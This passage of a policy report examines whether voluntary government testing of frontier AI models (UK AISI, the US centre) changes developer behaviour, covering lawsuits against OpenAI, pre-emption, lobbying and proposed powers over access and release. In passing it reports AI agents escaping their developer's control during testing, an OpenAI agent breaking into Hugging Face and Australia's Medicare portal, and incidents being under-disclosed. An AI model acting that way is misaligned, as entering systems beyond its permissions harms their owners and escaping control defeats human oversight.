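The more successful advisers also had ties to an enforcer. Washington's consultants had inspectors as colleagues, the nuclear institute could go to the regulator, and the Federal Aviation Administration can turn an NTSB recommendation into a rule. Responsible Care's codes went beyond the law, so no regulator enforced them. UK AISI has no enforcement partner, and the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 weren't designed to back up testers' advice.

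Finally, it matters who suffers if a firm ignores the advice. Injured workers cost their employers money, and Levine estimated that one random inspection saved an employer and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Airlines lose passengers after a crash. Much of the harm from chemical pollution falls on neighbours, and the chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, achieved the least of the three. Three industries are too few to prove a rule, but OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent fits the pattern, because the flaws endangered its own customers. Responsible Care's record is a reason to expect less from advice about flaws that would mainly harm third parties.

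## Do firms use consultation as a defence in court or against new laws?

An AI developer could cite a government test to a judge or legislators, much as King and Lenox feared chemical companies would cite Responsible Care. No developer is publicly known to have relied on government testing in court, and American law would probably give little help to one that tried. The evidence is much clearer in politics, where OpenAI has proposed letting the government examine its models in return for relief from state laws.

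### What official approval is worth in court

In an American negligence case, following a regulator's rules usually counts as evidence that a company was careful. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a company that obeyed every rule can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Regulators often set only minimum standards, and the company may know about dangers that the regulator doesn't.

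Florida goes a little further. Its courts presume that a product is not defective if it met government standards designed to prevent the harm, and the plaintiff then has to prove otherwise. But the presumption applies only to standards that a company must meet to sell the product. Developers can sell an AI model without any government test, so a good result from the US centre wouldn't trigger it.

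The strongest protection is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law and blocks a claim altogether. For medical devices, Congress has barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has twice decided whether this stopped patients from suing the manufacturer Medtronic, and it reached opposite answers.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after part of her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had allowed the company to sell the device because it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average. The Supreme Court let Lohr's claims go ahead because the FDA had compared her pacemaker with an older product and had not required it to have any particular design.

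*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had given the device full approval, after a type of review that took about 1,200 hours on average, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Riegel could not claim under state law that the approved design was unsafe. Patients can still sue if a company breaks the FDA's requirements.

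Thorough review alone is not enough, though. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court upheld a verdict for a musician who had lost an arm after an injection, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The law on drugs has no clause like the one on devices.

Government testers don't approve AI models or require a particular design, and Congress has not blocked lawsuits over models they have examined. A developer that argued for pre-emption based on a voluntary test would therefore have a weak case, even though testers may spend weeks on a model, far longer than the FDA spent on the average device like Lohr's.

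A test could even help someone suing the developer. If testers warn a developer about a flaw and someone is hurt because the developer didn't fix it, the warning is evidence that the developer knew. A promise of confidentiality usually doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over documents containing such warnings. This gives developers a legal reason to fix what testers find, but also to prefer vague reports.

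A government test may help a developer in court more than one would expect from the formal rules. Jurors who cannot follow an argument about AI safeguards might be impressed that government scientists had examined the safeguards, just as employers' policies impressed the judges in Edelman's research.

### What data protection consultation protects against

In Europe, a firm that consults its data protection authority avoids the fine for failing to consult. If the authority later punishes the firm for something else, it must take the firm's cooperation into account. People harmed by a breach can still claim compensation. The firm escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for what caused the damage, and the data protection regulation does not list consultation as a defence.

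Talking to a regulator can still help in court. In May 2025, days before Meta began training AI on Europeans' public posts, a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it. The judges refused. They assessed the law themselves, but noted that the Irish regulator, which had spent a year negotiating changes with Meta, took the same view. The ruling settled only the urgent request, but it is the clearest example of consultation giving an AI developer legal cover, although the regulator in this case had the power to ban the training.

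### The suits against OpenAI

Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Its claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. California followed in November with a suit about the break-in at Hugging Face.

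OpenAI also faces private suits, including three over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* gives the company's reasons for asking a federal court to dismiss those three.

| Plaintiff | Main allegation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | It denied enabling violence and cited its safety measures |
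| Eight states | ChatGPT endangers children, and OpenAI misled consumers about its safety | It cited parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users |
| California | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | It cited its technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards |
| Private plaintiffs in the three shooting suits | ChatGPT contributed to the attack | It argued that chatbots are not liable for criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product |

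None of these responses relies on government testing. OpenAI came closest in its reply to California, when it said it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report" on the break-in (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). So OpenAI does use outside scrutiny to defend its reputation, but it commissioned this review itself, after the harm was done.

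The cases are too recent to show what OpenAI will argue at trial. Much of the early dispute in Florida was about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint referred to a federal law on children's privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). A judge had sent it back to state court by mid-September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

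Companies also tend to begin by arguing that the law doesn't apply to them. In one of the shooting cases, a victim's widow is contesting OpenAI's free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If OpenAI wins that argument, or persuades a judge that ChatGPT is not a product, the court may never need to consider how carefully anyone tested it. Government tests would become useful only if those arguments failed.

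Government tests would be an awkward defence in California. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on OpenAI's own experiments, in which the company deliberately removed the protections it puts on public models. A government test of the public version provides very little evidence about whether those experiments were safe. UK AISI's findings about the hacking skills of OpenAI's models might support California's argument that the company knew they were dangerous.

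California also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how closely it supervised its experiments. The company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singled the company out over a problem "every major AI lab" had identified.

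This kind of claim makes it risky to oversell a government test. A developer that told customers its model was safe because UK AISI had examined it might be accused of misleading them, especially since the institute refuses to call any model safe.

The penalties could be trivial or enormous for OpenAI, depending on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. But California courts can count each misled customer as a violation, and OpenAI has a great many customers. The state also wants binding orders, which could matter more than the money if they dictated how OpenAI runs its experiments.

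*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida filed a motion on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Florida's lawyers argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such restrictions: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." A company's support for regulation can evidently be used against it in court. If the motion succeeds, other executives may become more careful about what restrictions they say they would accept.

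Some of the eight states' demands would also restrict work on self-improving AI unless OpenAI could show that the models shared human values. These suits could therefore provide some backup enforcement, and the potential cost is large enough to take seriously. They came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But a lawsuit takes years and usually begins after someone has been hurt, whereas testers want a developer to act before release.

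### Offers to trade testing for relief

In March 2025, while the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, which a redesigned US AI Safety Institute might run. Developers would share what they knew with officials in exchange for relief from state legislation, including pre-emption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

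OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down while Chinese ones such as DeepSeek were catching up. The concern is reasonable, since fifty states can't each run classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and it would be wasteful to try. But under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would earn relief from state laws by taking part in a voluntary partnership, whatever the testers found. The partnership could only recommend that the developer fix a serious flaw, while a state law could require it.

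OpenAI made a narrower offer to California that August, while legislators were considering SB 53, a bill on frontier model safety. It asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the US centre, or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already done both. Newsom signed SB 53 in September without that exemption. OpenAI's request remains the most direct known use of a testing agreement as an argument against a binding law.

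Another Californian bill, SB 813, would have created an actual safe harbour. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. Supporters hoped that expert certifiers could keep up with the technology better than legislators. The idea has an advantage over OpenAI's because developers would have had to meet a standard to get the protection. But developers would have chosen their certifier, which would have given certifiers a reason to compete by being lenient.

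Others have tried to override state AI laws without asking for testing in return. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When supporters tried to add pre-emption to a defence bill that autumn, 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

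The White House returned to the idea in March 2026, when it urged Congress to override state laws on AI development but leave general consumer protection law alone. Much of the states' current case against OpenAI could survive on those terms. The proposal also weakens the theory that developers get pre-emption in exchange for testing, since the administration was willing to grant it without testing.

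### Did voluntary testing take the place of legislation?

Britain began with voluntary testing, and ministers originally meant to build a law on it. In May 2024, sixteen companies made safety promises at a summit in Seoul. The Labour government elected that July planned a bill to make those promises legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). The government never published the bill, and the plan lapsed in 2026.

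The timing and the funding both fit the theory that voluntary testing took the place of legislation. By September 2024 the government had allocated £400 million to the institute until the end of the decade, and £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. The Tony Blair Institute also argued that the testers should not become a regulator, because they would lose their standing as trusted technical experts. But that argument was about who should enforce the rules, and the same paper supported binding duties for the largest developers to manage risks and report on them.

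Politics in Washington is a better explanation for the delay. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had put off the bill partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and that they worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The planned bill would have required developers to hand over models for testing. If ministers had thought voluntary testing was enough, they would have had no reason to draft it.

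Reynolds gave similar reasons when he rejected a testing law in December 2026, after Britain had changed prime minister. Ministers probably found it easier to do without a law because they could point to the institute when MPs asked what they were doing about AI, but there is little sign that the institute was why they dropped the bill.

A change of government had an even clearer effect in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Voluntary agreements with the testers survived, but nothing suggests that they persuaded Trump to revoke the order. He had promised to do so during his campaign.

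Trump's safety pact of September 2026 looks more like a substitute for a law. After alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, the president asked the leading companies to police themselves. By November his administration had not explained how it would check whether they were doing so, according to ABC News. With no stated monitoring, the pact requires even less of developers than the testing agreements, under which testers at least examine something. The pact didn't end the pressure for binding rules. The administration itself made incident reporting compulsory within weeks, and California and Florida continued their cases.

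Voluntary testing has not deterred state legislators either. OpenAI and Anthropic had both had agreements with the federal testers for a year when California adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed its own law on frontier models that December. If testing generally displaced legislation, it should have done so in these two states.

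Competition with China is the other common explanation for the lack of federal rules, but politicians use it to argue both for and against such rules. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that five Democratic senators complained in August 2026 that the administration's "unpredictable approach", including the order that took Anthropic's models offline, was driving customers towards Chinese AI. They wanted clear rules because of China. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that Chinese AI attracted customers mainly because it was cheaper and they could adapt the models themselves, but he agreed that the government's unpredictability made the problem worse.

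Developers have sometimes supported binding rules. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful models, but two years later he warned senators against requiring government approval before a release. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its chief executive publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. OpenAI's request for a better-funded US centre is weaker evidence of support for binding rules, because more money for testers costs a developer nothing and doesn't oblige it to do anything.

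Anthropic's position is harder to reconcile with the model that Maxwell and his colleagues developed, in which firms make voluntary improvements to stop a law from passing, because the company both took part in voluntary testing and supported a law, SB 53. It may have believed that the law was needed. SB 53 also required little new work from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and detailed system cards, and it would have forced less careful competitors to do some of the same work. A better test would be whether Anthropic, or any other developer, supports a law that lets testers delay its own next model.

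## Which added powers would make advice bind, and what might they cost?

British ministers kept the option of a binding law open through the autumn of 2026. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that he would look at regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, as Sandle reported. A government spokesperson said in September that "we should not assume" existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In December the Business Secretary, Reynolds, ruled out compulsory testing.

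Compulsory testing is one of several powers a government could add. Each would fix a different weakness of voluntary testing, and the weaker powers would have only minor drawbacks.

### Publishing findings and requiring a reply

UK AISI can already publish what it finds. A legal duty to publish would mainly protect testers from their own government, because officials could no longer block reports with a private instruction, as officials in Washington reportedly did. The duty wouldn't restrain a developer that is willing to accept bad publicity.

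In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes to Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the NSA director both sets the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't rely on developers for money and already have secure buildings and technical staff, though using them would add time and expense. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes would make the government's judgements more credible, but developers could still ignore them or stay out of the scheme.

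A duty to reply would put more pressure on developers. The US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer the NTSB's recommendations, and a developer could have the same time to state publicly whether it accepts a serious finding and what it has changed. Outsiders would learn how often developers reject advice, which is probably the biggest gap in the evidence about UK AISI. A developer could still say no, and its lawyers would presumably draft the answer with future lawsuits in mind. But a reply takes very little work to write, and testers could ask for this duty in their next voluntary agreement without waiting for a law.

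### Reporting incidents

Compulsory incident reports would cover failures that happen after testing or inside the company. American developers already have to report security incidents. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Reports of near misses would be especially useful to testers, who have few disasters to learn from.

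Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), said a reporting scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident". She added that companies also need to monitor their agents, because they can't report what they haven't noticed. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose the intrusion.

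Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra AI controls* that another change to the bill would widen the data that providers of essential services must consider when deciding whether to report a cyber incident. Reports from hospitals and power companies would reveal some AI failures that developers missed. But these reports would come only after something had gone wrong, and they would not require a developer to delay its next model.

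### Compelling access

A right to examine models would reach developers that never volunteer. It would also stop a developer from withdrawing access after criticism.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called in July 2026 for a dedicated British regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the argument that UK AISI has excellent technical staff but nothing connects their findings to regulatory action. The ten gaps listed by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise include the lack of a legal right to access and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

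The government's amendment to the cyber bill might create a limited right over developers that supply essential services. Smith objected that ministers had tabled it at the last substantive stage for amendments, probably leaving one day for proper scrutiny. It is also unclear whether the rest of the bill covers AI models. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions to find out whether that definition included generative AI, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

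A legal right to access might give testers little beyond the model itself. UK AISI's best-documented work with OpenAI depended on regular meetings and on private material that the company chose to share. Parliament could require a developer to hand over documents and a version of its model without safeguards, but it can't make engineers mention the weakness that worries them most. Even testers with complete access would need someone with the power to act on what they found.

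### Setting conditions and stopping a release

If a developer had to meet conditions before release, it would have to produce evidence that its model was acceptably safe. Testers would no longer have to prove that a disaster was likely, which they usually can't do. The committee also counts the lack of such a requirement among the ten gaps.

Somebody would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to make that decision rather than developers or testers. Without such a standard, a regulator could only ask for more documents, which developers would learn to produce without necessarily making their systems safer.

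Conditions could also give firms better cover than they have now. A developer whose model has met a regulator's conditions can truthfully say that the government allowed its release, which means much more to a customer or a judge than "tested by UK AISI". Full FDA approval protected Medtronic in court, whereas a brief review did not. Parliament could limit this protection by stating in the law that meeting the conditions is no defence.

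A power to stop a release would settle disputes where the testers think a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees. In October Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no frontier AI law he could use to enforce this. Howse reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

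Even this power would leave two large gaps. Metreweli, the head of MI6, warned that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*), which is literally true of open models. People in Britain could also download weights that a Chinese developer published abroad, whatever a British regulator had ordered. The committee therefore treats irreversible releases as a separate problem that needs stronger safeguards.

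The other gap is that a power over releases would not cover what happens before them. It would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. The committee also wants controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models, but Britain would struggle to enforce them in a Californian data centre.

In early December 2026 none of the four British and American proposals had become law:

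| Proposal | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, July | A regulator that can compel access, set conditions and intervene | Not adopted; Reynolds rejected compulsory testing |
| Federation of American Scientists, October | Independent assessors and published criteria for trusted partners | No public sign that the White House had adopted it |
| Cyber bill amendment, October | Powers to investigate AI-related cyber incidents and, on Smith's reading, to inspect developers | Tabled on 19 October; Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November |
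| Commons committee, November | Measures to close ten gaps, including powers over access and release | Formal government reply due around January 2027 |

### Japan and the European Union

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, relies on cooperation. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines and no power to block a model, so officials can do little if a company's answers are unsatisfactory.

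The Japanese government can still threaten to use other laws or pass a stricter one. In January 2026 it asked X to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month. But regulators elsewhere who could fine the company were also investigating, so the case doesn't show that guidance was enough.

The European Union has most of the stronger powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties through its AI Office were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, examine models or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever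 is higher.

Under the EU AI Act, developers do their own testing and can release a model without the AI Office examining or approving it. The Office can demand access to the model if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a serious risk. It therefore has less power over AI models than the FDA has over drugs, but much more than UK AISI has.

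The AI Office does not appear to have publicly fined a frontier developer or restricted a model in its first four months with these powers. Four months is too short to judge the powers useless. The Act encourages the Office to talk to a developer before making formal demands, so any early effect would probably happen in private. Ireland's data protection regulator also got its most important changes from Meta and LinkedIn in private. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

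### Would developers withhold their models?

On 6 December Reynolds argued that no country could pass a law on frontier AI on its own, and that much of the race is competition between the United States and China. If Britain legislated anyway and "lost access to the frontier models", it would have rules but nobody to regulate, which he thought was as bad as having the companies and no rules. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) also cites a Guardian report that officials feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

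Britain has a lot to lose. Narayan told Reuters in August that UK AISI could examine almost every frontier model from Western companies before release, which only the United States could match. British organisations also need the newest models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Two government pilots had found and fixed more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities by October, according to the Cabinet Office.

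Still, Reynolds and the officials were worried about different kinds of access. A developer that refuses to sell a model in Britain loses British revenue, but as long as testing is voluntary, it loses almost nothing by refusing to show UK AISI the model early.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects £300 million in profit from selling a model in Britain for a year. A law requires a test that costs £7 million and delays the British launch by four weeks, which costs another £23 million. The developer still makes £270 million, so it sells the model. It would stay away only if the law created a much larger cost. For example, if giving testers a version without safeguards carried a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the company £30 billion, the expected loss would be £300 million, and the developer would do better to leave Britain. So the testers' security may matter more to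 developers than the cost of the test. After UK AISI's incident in July, developers could reasonably ask for strong security guarantees.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She argues from this that regulation already slows British access. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so other causes, such as data protection rules or the order in which companies launch, must explain its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher despite its much stricter rules, which is some reassurance that binding powers wouldn't delay many more releases. However, the percentages don't distinguish a week's delay from a permanent refusal, and the EU has more than six times Britain's population, so companies have more reason to accept its demands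 than they would Britain's.

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This seems right for commercial products. If a developer had to let UK AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, it could no longer keep its British customers while shutting out British testers. But that requirement wouldn't settle a conflict with Washington like the one in September, and British customers might then have to wait for the model.

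Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. The committee agrees that no single measure is enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

Ministers would prefer an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification, according to Business Quarter. If the United States joined, this would solve the problem of losing access better than any British law could. But negotiations may take years and produce another set of voluntary promises. Prime Minister Burnham has kept open the option of acting before they finish, so developers still have some reason to fear a law.

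### Can an adviser stay separate from an enforcer?

Developers may also become less candid if testers can get them punished. An engineer who now tells UK AISI about a suspected weakness might instead wait for the testers to find it. A common reply is that UK AISI could remain an adviser while another body enforced the rules.

American aviation has collected safety reports both through its regulator and through a body with no power to punish. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes, but many distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could punish them. The next year NASA, which had no power over their licences, took over the reports and began removing names before sharing what it learned. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for punishment, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The scheme still exists,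 so people will evidently confide in an adviser if they believe it is kept separate from the enforcer.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI. A report about a new model's hacking ability would usually identify the developer, because only a few companies could have made it. A complete barrier would also defeat the purpose of adding an enforcer, since the regulator would never hear about serious faults a developer refused to fix.

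The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration offers a useful compromise. It pays for free workplace safety consultations that are separate from its inspections. The consultants don't issue fines and normally keep what they see confidential. But an employer who asks for a visit must agree to correct any serious hazard by a set date. If the employer doesn't, the consultants must refer the case for enforcement.

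UK AISI could work similarly. Developers could discuss most faults in confidence, and the institute would refer a case only if a serious fault remained after an agreed deadline. Developers and the institute would argue over which faults were serious, and developers would probably become more guarded about faults that are expensive to fix, which are also the ones that advice alone is least likely to fix.

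Some loss of candour may therefore be worth accepting, and the loss need not be large. Companies consult the FDA even though it can refuse their products, because they want its approval. UK AISI does not grant approvals, so under a new law developers would have less reason to approach it early unless the regulator took account of problems they had reported and fixed themselves.
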